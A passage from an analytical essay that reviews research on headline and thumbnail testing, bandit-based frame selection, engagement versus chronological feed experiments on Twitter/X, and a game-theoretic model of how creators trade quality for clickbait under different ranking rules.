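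where $E_n$ is the 1.03, 1.54 or 2.51 given above. With *s* and *e* both at 0.2 points, the apparent best of four gains 0.15 points instead of 0.21. It also appears better than it is. The dashboard would show it at about 1.69% on average, while its true rate would be about 1.55%. Stopping a test at a favourable moment, as Upworthy's editors could, would exaggerate this further.

Testing more versions on the same audience leaves fewer viewers for each. The table assumes about 14,300 viewers in total, which is four times the average for an Upworthy package.

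| Versions tested | Gain from a perfect test | Gain from a test on 14,300 viewers |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.21 points | 0.15 points |
| 10 | 0.31 points | 0.16 points |
| 100 | 0.50 points | 0.10 points |

For a publisher of this size, testing 100 headlines would be worse than testing four. But with ten times as many viewers, the best of 100 would gain about 0.27 points. Large creators can therefore usefully test more options than small ones, and a platform can test more than any creator. According to Social Media Today's *YouTube tests variable display sizes for video thumbnails*, MrBeast's team makes up to 20 thumbnails for each video, which would be wasteful for a channel with a few hundred viewers.

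The same arithmetic shows how bait can spread without anyone intending it. Suppose bait and clicks have a correlation of 0.3 across a writer's drafts. Choosing the best of ten drafts by clicks alone would yield a headline with 0.46 standard deviations more bait than the average draft. If the correlation were negative, the same selection would reduce bait. The effect depends on how bait relates to the outcome the test measures, and platforms have changed that outcome.

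### Platforms take over the testing

Upworthy had to build its own testing system, but YouTube now provides one to creators. YouTube (2025) said creators had used its thumbnail test more than 15 million times. A year later, the combined total for title and thumbnail tests was above 40 million, according to a company post that the technology blogger Nick Heer quotes in *Next Year, YouTube Will Allow Testing Different Versions of the Same Video* (2026). That is over 1,200 times as many tests as Upworthy's archive contains.

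The tool picks its winner by watch time. The best of the three versions it allows is on average only about 0.85*s* above the mean, but the creator can repeat the test on every video with little effort. El Destape's *YouTube sumó pruebas A/B para videos* adds that YouTube keeps a small control group that sees only the original version. A test can find a winner, find that the versions perform similarly, or be inconclusive. According to the article, channels with little traffic will probably get more inconclusive results, which is consistent with the calculations above.

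On 23 September 2026, YouTube announced that creators would also be able to test the video itself. Digiday's *YouTube invests in AI agents, live ‘gamification,’ and editing tools* reports that they will upload up to three cuts behind a single link, perhaps with different pacing or tone, and learn which one kept people watching longest. The tool will also show where viewers stop watching each cut, according to Spider's Web's *Ten sam film na YouTubie, trzy różne wersje* (2026). Al Bayan's *3 نسخ لفيديو واحد.. ماذا تخفي عنك خوارزمية يوتيوب؟*, citing The Verge, reports that small groups of viewers will see the cuts first, and that after seven days the creator can adopt the winner or let YouTube decide.

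Marques Brownlee, a technology reviewer with more than 21 million subscribers, called the feature possibly the worst idea YouTube has had. He asked whether viewers would know they were in a test, and how they would make sense of comments about a scene missing from their cut. Championat's *На YouTube введут выпуск разных версий одного видео* relays a more serious worry from IGN, a games site, that a reviewer could film a favourable and an unfavourable verdict and keep the one that drew more traffic. Heer reports that automated analysis will check whether the cuts are similar enough to test. That may not offer much protection, because changing one sentence can reverse a review's conclusion while leaving nearly all the footage the same. The feature is due in 2027, so there are no results yet.

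YouTube announced "dynamic thumbnails" at the same time. The creator supplies three images, and the software shows each segment of the audience the one it predicts will engage that segment most. For example, it can show a shocked face to viewers who respond to that and a large sum of money to viewers who respond to that instead. Unlike an ordinary test, which stops once it finds a winner, dynamic thumbnails can keep all three images in use indefinitely. They also work on old videos.

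### Choosing frames with a bandit

Many uploads to short-video platforms have no thumbnail that anyone chose. *Billion-Scale Thumbnail Optimization for Uncurated Short-Form Videos via Multi-Armed Bandits* (Han, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that picks one for them on a major short-video platform, which previously showed a frame from the middle of each video. The paper doesn't name the platform, but all of its authors work at Google.

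The new system divides a video into equal segments, discards blurred frames, and scores the rest with a model of visual quality. The best frame from each segment becomes a candidate, which gives each video fewer than ten. The model's positive training examples were creators' own thumbnails that had performed well, and its negative examples included random frames that looked quite different. The system therefore applies some of what creators found by trial and error to videos whose makers never experimented with thumbnails.

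A multi-armed bandit algorithm then chooses among the candidates. The name comes from slot machines, where a gambler must divide his coins between machines that seem to pay well and ones he has barely tried. An A/B test usually splits viewers evenly until it ends, but a bandit shifts them towards the better versions as results come in, so fewer people see the worse ones.

The method that Han and colleagues used, Thompson sampling, keeps a range of plausible success rates for each frame. Success means a sustained playback or a visit that meets the platform's standard, and failure means that the viewer skips or ignores the video. Suppose frame A has had 30 successes in 1,000 showings and frame B has had 1 in 50. A's record is better, at 3% against 2%, but B has had so few showings that its true rate might be 5%. Starting from no prior information, the software describes the two rates by the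 distributions

$$\theta_A \sim \text{Beta}(31,\,971), \qquad \theta_B \sim \text{Beta}(2,\,50),$$

in which the first number is one more than the successes and the second is one more than the failures. For each new viewer it draws a random value from each distribution and shows the frame with the higher draw. B wins some of these draws, so it gets more showings and the software learns more about it. If B keeps failing, its distribution narrows around a low value and it seldom appears again.

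Randomness also helps because results arrive with a delay. Without randomness, a rule would show every viewer the same frame until new data came in. Thompson sampling keeps trying several frames even when traffic surges.

Han and colleagues tested the system for weeks on about 5% of users and compared results from the final seven days with those of a control group that saw the usual middle frame. They also tried showing the candidate thumbnails at random.

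| Change from the usual frame | Satisfied click-through rate | Satisfied visits | Satisfied users | Satisfied engagement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice among candidates | −0.86% | −0.33% | −0.28% | −0.97% |
| Thompson sampling | +1.72% | +0.78% | +0.68% | +3.23% |

The typical candidate was thus worse than the frame it replaced, and the gain came from finding the exceptions. The quality model added little compared with live reactions from viewers. Using it alone to choose a better fixed frame improved no measure by more than 0.08%. When the team later gave the bandit a head start based on quality scores and made it weigh recent behaviour more heavily, the click-through measure rose by only another 0.11%, mainly because of new uploads. The effect grew again after the full launch, which Han and colleagues attribute to the extra traffic helping the bandit learn faster.

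Gains of 1% to 3% are modest for any one video, but the system covers billions of them. The measures of "satisfied" viewing combine long watch time with positive actions such as likes and saves. This makes them more informative than clicks alone, but nobody asked the viewers whether they were satisfied.

### Who made the thumbnail?

At Upworthy, people wrote the headlines and people had the last word. The newer systems divide the work differently.

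| System | Source of the versions | Who or what chooses | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upworthy's tests | Writers | Editors | Clicks |
| YouTube's title and thumbnail tests | Creator | Software | Share of watch time |
| YouTube's dynamic thumbnails | Creator | Software, for each audience segment | Expected engagement |
| Han and colleagues' bandit | Software, using the creator's footage | Software | A qualifying visit or sustained playback |

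The bandit might pick a frame in which a man seems about to fall off a roof, when in fact he steps safely back. The creator filmed the moment but never proposed it as a cover, and no engineer chose it. Under the algorithm hypothesis, this would count as the platform's doing. If the creator had uploaded the same image and a YouTube test had selected it, the choice would look like creator adaptation, although viewers would see the same thing.

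Upworthy's editors could overrule the test results, and sometimes did. A creator who uses YouTube's tools can still leave a deceptive image out of the test, but YouTube sets the measure that picks the winners in tens of millions of tests. Changing that measure could change the winners in all of them without any creator having a new idea. This ties creators' search for what captures attention much more closely to the platform's goals than when they guessed at the ranking rule from noisy statistics.

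Creators still largely determine the range of choices. Software that selects frames can only use scenes that were filmed, but YouTube's assistant, Ask Studio, can now draft a thumbnail from a written request, using the channel's earlier thumbnails as a guide, according to Digital Magazin's *YouTube Studio bekommt Kontrolle über Thumbnails, die diesen Namen verdient*.

Winning versions also spread beyond the channel that tested them. ScoutYT's *YouTube Competitor Thumbnail & Title Tracker* sells creators alerts when a rival changes a title or thumbnail, and invites them to "steal" the ones that win. A small channel can benefit from tests it has too few viewers to run. But once many channels copy the same trick, the advantage measured in the original test may shrink or vanish, because that test compared the new version with others for the same video while competitors' thumbnails stayed the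 same.

### Does watch time remove bait?

Digital Magazin and El Destape both argue that judging by watch time works against clickbait. They are partly right. Suppose an honest thumbnail brings 50 viewers per thousand impressions, and each watches for four minutes, which makes 200 minutes. A misleading one brings 100 viewers, but they expected something else and leave after a minute, which makes 100 minutes. A test that measures watch time would pick the honest thumbnail, even though the misleading one gets twice as many clicks.

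Suppose instead that the thumbnail only exaggerates. The same 50 people watch for four minutes each, and the exaggeration draws another 30, who leave disappointed after 80 seconds. Those 30 add 40 minutes, so the exaggerated thumbnail wins by 240 minutes to 200. (All these numbers are invented.) If YouTube compares total watch time between equal groups, every disappointed viewer adds to the total. A misleading thumbnail loses only if it also puts off people who would have enjoyed the video, or makes them leave sooner. A thumbnail that hides the real subject therefore does much worse on this measure than one that oversells it.

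Misleading thumbnails still attract large audiences. In *Separating Clicks from Baits*, Naveed, Pervez and colleagues (2026) collected 1,359 YouTube videos with misleading thumbnails from eight countries. Together the videos had more than 7.6 billion views, an average of about 5.6 million each. The researchers deliberately looked for such videos, partly by following YouTube's recommendations from one to the next, and aimed to collect equal numbers of misleading and honest ones. The study therefore can't show how common misleading thumbnails are, or whether watch-time tests have made them rarer.

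A platform could instead check whether a thumbnail matches its video. The best model in the study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 2024, classified 93.8% of videos correctly. But Naveed and colleagues had discarded every video on which their two human annotators disagreed, so the test left out the hard cases. False alarms would also matter more in an ordinary feed. If one thumbnail in 20 were misleading, and a model caught 94% of those but wrongly flagged 7% of the others, most of its flags would be wrong.

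Such a check would catch false promises but miss bait that delays what it promised. For example, one cut of a ten-minute video might answer the question in its title in the first minute, and another in the ninth. The later answer may well keep people watching longer, even if most of them would rather have had it sooner. Neither cut misleads viewers about the subject, so the slower one would win on watch time. Thumbnail tests can't detect this kind of bait because every thumbnail leads to the same video, but tests of whole cuts can. YouTube could find out how often such bait wins by asking viewers of each cut, a day later, whether they were glad they had watched.

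## Experiments that change what users see or what creators receive

Thumbnail tests change how content is presented but keep the ranking rule the same. Researchers can also take existing posts and compare what two ranking rules would select from them. Because both rules choose from the same posts, the difference between the selections is due to the algorithm, at least for the content creators make today. Experiments that change what creators receive are rarer and mostly need a platform's cooperation.

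### Two selections of tweets

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues compared Twitter's engagement ranking with a chronological feed in February 2023. They registered their hypotheses in advance and recruited 806 American users through a crowd-working site. Each participant installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm had picked for them and covered the page so they couldn't read it yet. At the same time, the researchers fetched the ten latest tweets from accounts the participant followed.

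Participants then rated both sets of tweets, mixed in random order. For each tweet, they reported which emotions the author expressed, which emotions they felt, and whether they wanted to see similar tweets on Twitter. For political tweets, they also said whether the author was hostile to the other side, and how they now felt about their own side and their opponents. Readers can misjudge an author, so the researchers also had GPT-4, a language model, rate the emotions and hostility expressed in the tweets, and got similar results.

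Of the political tweets that the algorithm chose, 62% expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological feed. The share expressing hostility to the other side was also higher, at 46% compared with 38%. Across all tweets, the algorithm increased expressed anger by 0.47 standard deviations, about twice its effect on sadness or anxiety. Readers also felt somewhat worse about their political opponents after reading the algorithm's choices. The researchers had expected the algorithm to make readers happier and less angry, because they assumed that a platform keeps whichever ranking brings people back. Readers did report more happiness, but they also reported more anger, sadness and anxiety.

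In a run of ten political tweets, then, the algorithm raised the number of angry ones from five to about six. The effect is real but smaller than the strongest form of the algorithm hypothesis would predict.

Even that one extra tweet may not be due to ranking alone, because the chronological feed contained only accounts the user followed, while the engagement feed also included others. Those other accounts may explain why the engagement feed showed people more tweets from their political opponents. Tweets from the other side made up 16% of political tweets in the engagement feed and 11% in the chronological one, while the share from the reader's own side barely changed. This is the opposite of a filter bubble, in which an algorithm hides opposing views.

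### Ranking by what people say they want

An angry tweet isn't necessarily bait, and asking participants whether they want to see such tweets is a closer test of whether it is. Overall, they wanted the algorithm's tweets slightly more than the chronological ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they wanted its political tweets less, by 0.18. Twitter's own randomised experiments had found that the engagement feed makes people spend more time on the platform, so the extra time came with little extra satisfaction.

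Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the answers. They scored each tweet 1 if the participant wanted to see more like it, 0 if indifferent and −1 if not, and kept the ten highest-scoring tweets out of about twenty. This feed was less angry, partisan and hostile than the engagement feed, and readers felt happier. The analysis was exploratory and did not test a registered hypothesis.

Letting people choose what they see could also strengthen echo chambers, in which people mostly encounter opinions they share. Almost all the fall in partisanship came from dropping tweets by the reader's opponents. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, but hostility towards the other side did not.

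There may be a simple remedy. A three-point scale produces many ties, and the researchers tried breaking them in favour of tweets without hostility to the other side. The resulting feed satisfied stated preferences just as well, contained much less divisive material and did not narrow people's reading in the same way. However, it had only about twenty tweets to choose from, half of them picked for engagement. A platform could search thousands of posts for civil ones by opponents, so the trade-off might be milder in practice. (Modellers have since used these ratings to test a theory of how creators compete.)

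Some platforms already give users' stated preferences a little weight in their rankings. Milli and colleagues describe a workshop where 18 experts from seven content-ranking platforms agreed that many companies predict both users' clicks and their survey answers, and that using the survey predictions can improve retention. Ranking by stated preferences therefore doesn't necessarily hurt business. The practical difficulty is that people rarely answer surveys but produce engagement data every time they open the app.

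To look for lasting effects, which reading twenty tweets in one sitting can't reveal, Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned active American users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Users who moved from the chronological to the algorithmic feed engaged more, and their political opinions shifted in a conservative direction. Nature Asia's *X’s algorithm may influence political attitudes* (2026) reports that the study had nearly 5,000 participants and that the shift persisted even after users went back to a chronological feed. Earlier experiments that switched the algorithm off on Meta's platforms had found no political effects.

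Because of this persistence, a chronological feed may not be a neutral baseline. If an algorithm introduces people to accounts that they then follow, those accounts stay in their chronological feed after the algorithm is switched off. An experiment that switches it off for a few weeks would then remove only part of its influence and understate its effect.

### Why a small number of replies may matter

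Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, collected the feeds of 715 American users of X in September and October 2024, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. To avoid the problem of strangers' posts, they looked only at posts from accounts that users followed and examined which ones the algorithm was more likely to promote into the "For You" feed. The study is observational, but this design separates the algorithm's choices from the user's choice of whom to follow.

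Epstein and colleagues compared the promoted posts with what users said they valued in life. They used the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring, societal security and the preservation of nature. A language model, trained further on human judgements, estimated how strongly each post expressed each value, with an adjustment for differences in how people read the same post. A regression then estimated which values made promotion more likely.

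For each participant, the researchers ranked the 19 values by personal importance and compared that order with the order in which the algorithm favoured them. They made the same comparison for posts from the accounts the participant followed and for posts the participant reacted to. A rank correlation of 1 means the two orders are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

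| Correlation with users' own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts from followed accounts | about 0.30 | about 0.30 |
| What the algorithm promoted | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Posts users liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts users reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts users replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People thus follow accounts that broadly share their values, and like and repost content that fits those values. The algorithm tends to pick posts that fit less well, with an average correlation of −0.15 across all users. Replies are the only kind of engagement in the table that comes close to this pattern.

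Replies made up 6.8% of the recorded engagement. But a reply was worth 27 likes under the 2023 weights, so if all the other reactions had been likes, replies would have accounted for about two-thirds of the total weight. Epstein and colleagues suggest a loop in which a Democrat replies to a post she objects to, and the algorithm predicts that she will reply to more posts like it and shows her more of them. If so, her urge to argue could be an audience weakness.

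This explanation has spread more widely than the evidence warrants. Stanford University's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* summarises the finding as showing that people are more likely to engage with content they disagree with than with content they find palatable, but the table shows the opposite for likes and reposts, which account for most engagement. The evidence about individual replies is also thin. The researchers had 961 labelled reactions from 149 people, and only 6.8% of them, about 65, were replies. They say the loop still needs a causal test with much more data.

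The gap between the parties has another possible explanation. The algorithm favoured posts that expressed tradition, conformity to rules and societal security, and disfavoured those about caring and concern for others. If it did this for everyone, Democrats' feeds could match their values less well on average even if no Democrat replied in anger. The most popular posts in people's feeds also fitted Republicans' values better. Epstein told 404 Media (*X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*, 2026) that the gap might arise because the two sides encounter different things or because they react differently.

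A preregistered replication again found a negative correlation for Democrats (−0.20), but a slightly positive one for Republicans (0.04). The mismatch for Democrats therefore looks fairly well supported, but the claim that the algorithm works against both sides does not.

X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, has more or less endorsed this mechanism. 404 Media quotes him as saying predicted replies had been the biggest reason users saw ragebait. He added that X had since made predicted replies count 15 times as much on friends' posts, and that this had cut ragebait roughly tenfold. His account is useful because he could see X's internal data, but he was also defending a product he used to run.

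None of this directly shows how much of the feed is bait. Someone who values security may not want to read about burglaries, and someone who ranks tradition last may enjoy posts about old churches. A poor match between the feed and a user's values suggests that she wouldn't choose that feed, but it is weaker evidence than her answer to a direct question about a post.

In a related experiment, *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), participants chose the values they wanted in their feed, and software re-ordered existing posts to match. The new order was uncorrelated with that of the engagement feed. This suggests that engagement ranking doesn't account for people's values, rather than working against them, which is a milder conclusion than the negative correlations above support. Either way, engagement is a poor guide to what people say they care about. A feed built on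 values might also shut out opponents, as the stated-preference feed did, and Epstein told 404 Media that he found the prospect of such "value echo chambers" scary.

### Does hostility hold attention?

Ranking by engagement promotes hostile posts only if those posts hold people's attention. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez Durán and colleagues (2025), in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, tested whether they do in a field experiment that used a browser extension to hide toxic posts from randomly chosen users. Those users spent less time on the platforms than the control group, and their own posts became less toxic.

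The fall in time spent suggests that the toxic posts had been holding people's attention. It doesn't show that people regretted reading them, since removing posts they were glad to read could also reduce time spent. A platform that reduces toxicity may therefore lose some viewing time, at least at first. This doesn't necessarily contradict the experts in Milli and colleagues' paper who said that survey answers can improve retention. Minutes per day and the chance that someone is still a user next year can move in opposite directions, as Facebook's experience with notifications shows.

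The effect on users' own posts matters more for working out what users cause and what the algorithm causes. The experiment controlled only what people saw, but this changed what they wrote. Part of the effect may be that people can't answer insults they haven't seen. Still, hostile posts can lead to more hostile posts even among people who have never thought about how many people their posts reach. A ranking rule that promotes hostility would then increase the number of hostile posts as well as select them, and a comparison of two feeds drawn from the same set of posts would miss that increase.

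### Giving producers a random boost

Those users changed their posts because of what they read. Creators can also change their posts because of the engagement they receive, and the largest experiment on this took place inside Twitter. *How Do Content Producers Respond to Engagement on Social Media Platforms?* (Mummalaneni, Yoganarasimhan and Pathak, 2023) analyses a test on about 4.9 million users in September 2021. Twitter put a third of them in a boosted group and the rest in a control group. For two weeks, it multiplied the ranking score of every tweet by a boosted user by 16, so that other people saw those tweets more often and higher up. Users did not know which group they were in. View counts weren't public at the time, so they could notice only the extra likes, retweets and replies.

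Random boosting changes how much engagement people receive for reasons unrelated to how good or how active they are. This indirect method was deliberate, because a platform can't order people to like a tweet, and inventing likes would mean lying to its users. The platform also can't learn much by comparing popular users with unpopular ones, because good writers may both post more and attract more engagement.

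Boosted users received 724 engagements on average, compared with 269 in the control group, but the median was 8 in both. Most of the extra attention evidently went to a few accounts, and a typical boosted user may hardly have noticed a difference. The researchers then compared the groups' activity in the two weeks after the boost ended.

| Activity in the following two weeks | Control group | Added by the boost | Relative change |
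|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes on Twitter | 589.5 | 6.0 | 1.0% |
| Tweets written | 38.3 | 0.66 | 1.7% |
| Likes given to others | 145.3 | 2.4 | 1.7% |

So producers posted slightly more, but the effect of engagement varied widely among users. In a model that allows each user to respond differently, one extra engagement added about 8 seconds to the average user's time on Twitter. For each of the most responsive 1%, it added more than two minutes. Those users had older accounts and more connections than others but visited less regularly, so a like may matter more to people who are gradually leaving the platform.

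The estimated effect of an extra like, however, depends heavily on the method. Dividing the additional tweets by the additional engagements, the simplest calculation, gives one more tweet for roughly every 700 engagements, while the more flexible model gives one for every 24. One likely reason is that the simple figure reflects mainly the popular accounts that received most of the extra engagement, to whom one more like matters little, whereas the model estimates a response for each user and then averages across users. Mummalaneni and colleagues prefer the model for this reason. The table is the safer guide to how much the experiment as a whole changed behaviour, because it relies only on the random assignment.

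### More posts, or different ones?

The study counted tweets without examining their content, which matters more for the coupling hypothesis. Other research on content has produced conflicting results. Mummalaneni and colleagues cite a study by Burtch and colleagues in which Reddit users who received an award then wrote posts similar to the one that had won it. Huang, Kaul and Narayanan found the opposite on an image-sharing site. The Reddit result agrees with Gurjar and colleagues' finding that people who suddenly become popular repeat what made them popular. Perhaps writers return to a subject that won an award while photographers prefer to try something new, but two platforms are too few to tell.

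Even a careful reading of the boosted tweets would have had limited value, because the boost multiplied the score of everything a person wrote by 16, whether it was furious or mundane. Unlike a change to the weight on replies, the boost didn't favour one kind of tweet over another. Boosted users could still notice which of their tweets did best, and would have had more reactions to learn from.

The participants were also mostly ordinary users. In the two weeks before the experiment, the median participant wrote about six tweets and received three likes. Such users have little reason to study the ranking rule, and Twitter did not pay them for reach, though X later paid some creators for it. MrBeast's staff would probably respond differently to a sixteenfold boost, and they would try to work out what had caused it.

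### When one producer gains, another loses

Creators compete for places in the same feed, which makes experiments on them difficult. Milli and colleagues could ignore this problem because two people can read different feeds without affecting each other. If a boosted tweet moves up, another tweet moves down, possibly one from the control group. Statisticians call this interference, and it can distort the results. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each group would normally get 10 likes. If the boost raises one group to 14 and lowers the other to 8 by displacing its tweets, a comparison would show a difference of 6 likes, though the boosted users gained only 4.

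Twitter limited the problem by boosting only about 0.8% of its active users, and Mummalaneni and colleagues saw no spillover onto the control group. But they point out that if Twitter multiplied everyone's scores by 16, the order of tweets would stay the same and nobody would gain exposure. A platform therefore can't use the 1.7% increase in tweets to predict what would happen if it boosted everyone.

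They get around this by estimating how a producer responds to one extra engagement, which should be the same however many others are being boosted. But Mummalaneni and colleagues warn that the platform may have to take those engagements from other producers. People who receive engagement also give more of it, which offsets this slightly. Each engagement received leads to about a tenth of one given, which would in turn lead to a hundredth, and so on. If that ratio held at every step, these further engagements would add only about 11% to the original effect.

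A change to the ranking rule affects every creator at once, and it can raise some kinds of content only by lowering others. Creators who lose reach may then copy those who gain it. An experiment on a small, scattered group is designed to exclude the effects of this competition, even though competition is much of what drives creators to adapt.

### Posts written for the existing rule

In Milli and colleagues' experiment, 52% of the political tweets in the chronological feed expressed anger, but people had written those tweets for a Twitter that ranked posts by engagement. People may be angry about politics and say so under any ranking. Or they may have learned that angry posts reach more people, and so write angrily for all their followers, including the few who read in chronological order. The experiment would produce the same result in either case. If the ranking changed permanently, the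 share of angry tweets would stay near 52% in the first case and fall in the second. The researchers raise the second possibility themselves and note that the algorithm's long-run effect may be larger than the one they measured.

Gauthier and colleagues ran their experiment for seven weeks, but even a much longer one would have given creators little reason to write differently. A few thousand people with a different feed are too few to change any creator's statistics noticeably on a platform with hundreds of millions of users.

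A more informative experiment would change what creators receive for particular kinds of post. A platform could rank some creators' posts by predicted replies and others' by whether readers say they want more like them, then compare what the two groups write three months later. Creators copy one another, so it would be better to assign whole communities than individuals, perhaps by language or subject, with knitters under one rule and chess players under the other. Readers would need to be in the same community as the creators they follow, or their feeds would mix posts ranked under both rules. The platform would also need many communities, since knitters and chess players would write differently even under the same rule.

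## Models of creators competing for recommendations

Modellers can work out mathematically how creators would respond to a permanent change in the ranking rule, but only for creators whose aims and knowledge they have specified. They usually treat creators as players in a game and look for an equilibrium. Most such models equate engagement with benefit to the user, so they cannot represent bait. The model in *Clickbait vs. Quality* can, which makes it the most useful one here.

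### Quality, bait and refusal

In the model of Immorlica and colleagues, two or more creators each make one item with some amount of quality, *q*, and bait, *b*. Getting engagement through bait takes less effort than through quality, so creators would use only bait if users accepted every item. But users refuse any item that would leave them worse off than doing something else, which limits how much bait creators can use.

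The game has four stages:

1. All creators choose their quality and bait at the same time, and pay the cost whether or not anyone sees the result.
2. A user arrives who has some tolerance for bait, *t*.
3. The platform knows this tolerance. It drops every item that would give the user negative utility and recommends the one that scores highest under its ranking rule.
4. The user consumes the item if its utility is at least zero.

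A creator earns 1 for being recommended, minus the cost of the item, and so cares only about reach. In the main version of the model,

$$\text{utility} = q - \frac{b}{t} + a, \qquad \text{engagement} = q + b, \qquad \text{cost} = q + \gamma b,$$

where *a* is what an item is worth to the user if its creator makes no effort, and γ, the cost of a unit of bait, lies between 0 and 1. Immorlica and colleagues have Twitter in mind, where a few sensational words are cheap and checking facts takes time. In their version for TikTok, bait is whatever keeps people watching after they have stopped benefiting.

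They compare ranking by engagement, ranking by quality alone, and choosing at random among the items the user would accept. Ranking by quality is an idealized benchmark, because a platform often can't observe quality.

Under engagement ranking, creators add bait until the user is only just willing to consume the item. Any more would lose the user, and any less would miss engagement that takes little effort to get. Creators also vary their effort, because only a random mixture of effort levels is stable. If one creator always worked equally hard, a rival could win every time by working slightly harder. They would keep outdoing each other until the prize was no longer worth the effort, and then one would do better to give up.

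### A worked example

Suppose two creators compete for identical users with *t* = 1, so that utility is *q* − *b* + *a*, where *a* ≥ 0, and adding bait takes no effort. Each creator adds bait until utility falls to zero, at *b* = *q* + *a*. Engagement is then 2*q* + *a*, so the higher-quality item wins. The numbers are an illustration, but the formulas in the paper give the same results.

In equilibrium, each creator picks a quality at random between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Against this rival, an item of quality 0.3 wins 30% of the time and costs 0.3 to make, so it breaks even on average. Every other quality in the range also breaks even, and going above 1 would cost more than the prize, so neither creator can gain by changing strategy. The user gets the better of the two items, which has an average quality of 2/3.

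| Ranking rule | Quality consumed | Bait consumed | Users' gain | Engagement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 2/3 | 2/3 + *a* | 0 | 4/3 + *a* |
| Quality | 2/3 | 0 | 2/3 + *a* | 2/3 |
| Random | 0 | 0 | *a* | 0 |

The last two rows assume that creators who have no reason to add bait leave it out. Creators put as much effort into their content under engagement ranking as under quality ranking, but the bait cancels everything that users would have gained from that effort.

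Suppose researchers ran a feed experiment on this platform after creators had adapted to engagement ranking. If they switched a few users to ranking by quality, nothing would change for those users, because the higher-quality item also has more bait and already ranked first. If they gave other users random recommendations, the average quality those users saw would fall from 2/3 to 1/2, while their utility would stay at zero. The researchers would conclude that engagement ranking does no harm and may even help. But if the platform ranked by quality for everyone, users' utility would rise from 0 to 2/3 + *a* once creators had adjusted.

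The example is extreme, since every adapted item is worth exactly nothing to every user. On the real Twitter, re-ranking existing tweets by stated preference did make Milli and colleagues' participants happier. But the example shows how an experiment can measure no effect from an algorithm that is responsible for the whole loss. As the coupling hypothesis describes, creators add all the bait in this example, but only because the ranking rule rewards it.

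### The general results and their conditions

Immorlica and colleagues prove that quality and bait rise together in equilibrium if users are identical and bait takes effort to produce, because users tolerate more bait only when it comes with more quality. If users differ in their tolerance for bait, the pattern holds among items aimed at the same kind of user but not necessarily across all items, so a lurid thumbnail may be a poor guide to a video's quality.

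They also show that engagement ranking can leave users worse off than random recommendation. If users are identical, this always happens when *a* is positive, and both rules leave users with nothing when *a* is zero or negative. If users differ, engagement ranking is worse in some examples and better in others, so the result does not hold in general.

The quality people consume can fall as bait becomes more expensive. In the worked example with *a* = 0 and bait costing 0.5 per unit, an item with quality *x* also needs bait of *x*, so it costs 1.5*x*. Creators then draw quality evenly from 0 to 2/3, and the better of two draws averages 4/9, compared with 2/3 when bait is free. Creators still need bait to compete, so they spend money on it that would otherwise go into quality. With identical users, engagement ranking matches quality ranking in the average quality consumed only if bait is free.

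Immorlica and colleagues suggest that platforms could therefore raise quality by publishing their ranking rules, because creators would waste less effort working out how to game them. But higher quality doesn't necessarily make users better off. With *a* = 0, users gain nothing whether bait is free or costs 0.5. With *a* = 1, the same rise in the cost of bait cuts the quality consumed from 0.67 to about 0.14. Yet users' gain rises from 0 to about 0.08, because some creators stop adding bait before they have used up all of the user's patience. In that case, a platform that published its rules would get better content with more bait, and users would be slightly worse off.

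Engagement ranking can even produce less engagement than quality ranking when creators adapt and users differ enough in their tolerance for bait. This can't happen with a fixed set of items, because engagement ranking picks the most engaging item that the user will accept. Suppose adding bait takes no effort and *a* = 1. Half the users tolerate almost no bait, and the other half have a tolerance of 0.5. No item can suit both groups and still carry as much bait as the tolerant group would accept, so each of the two creators picks a group at random and makes an item for it. Creators put less effort into an item for a smaller audience, so quality never exceeds 0.5 in items for the intolerant group or 0.25 in items for the tolerant one. A quarter of the time, both creators choose the tolerant group, and intolerant users find nothing they will accept. Average engagement is about 0.41, compared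 with 0.67 under quality ranking, where the creators compete for all users.

The proof covers cases with many distinct groups, though simulations in the paper suggest that two are enough. When users are identical, the result reverses. In the table above, engagement ranking yields 4/3 + *a* and quality ranking yields 2/3. Whether ranking on engagement harms a platform's business therefore depends on how much its users differ.

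### A check on Twitter data

Immorlica and colleagues tested the link between quality and bait on survey data that Milli and colleagues had collected from Twitter users. They used a tweet's likes and readers' ratings of how angry its author seemed as stand-ins for quality and bait, respectively. Angrier tweets had more likes, but the rank correlations were weak.

| Feed | All tweets | Political | Not political |
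|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Chronological | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.00 |

All but the last are statistically significant. Immorlica and colleagues suggest that the correlations may be weak because participants used the anger scale differently.

A bigger problem with the test is that likes are themselves a form of engagement. If anger attracts likes, the data would show the same pattern even if angry tweets were no better than others. The paper has some evidence for this simpler explanation, because many other emotions also go with more likes, including positive ones, which aren't bait. The data are consistent with the model but hardly test it, because nobody measured how much effort went into a tweet or how good it was.

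### Users who cannot foresee regret

Users in this model refuse any item with negative utility, so they never regret one. Bait can cancel out what they would have gained, but it can't make them worse off than if they had stayed away. The model therefore leaves out much of what makes an audience's weaknesses harmful. Immorlica and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that real users may not be able to judge an item before consuming it.

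The worked example extends to users who foresee only half of the harm that bait does to them. These users choose as if their tolerance were 2 instead of 1, so the paper's formulas still give the creators' behaviour. The users' true utility remains *q* − *b* + *a*, and the table takes *a* = 0. Its last row, in which users foresee none of the harm, follows from the same reasoning about effort and prizes.

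| Harm that users foresee | Cost of bait | Quality consumed | Bait consumed | Users' true gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 |
| All | 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0 |
| Half | 0 | 0.67 | 1.33 | −0.67 |
| Half | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.67 | −0.33 |
| None | 0.5 | 0 | 1.33 | −1.33 |

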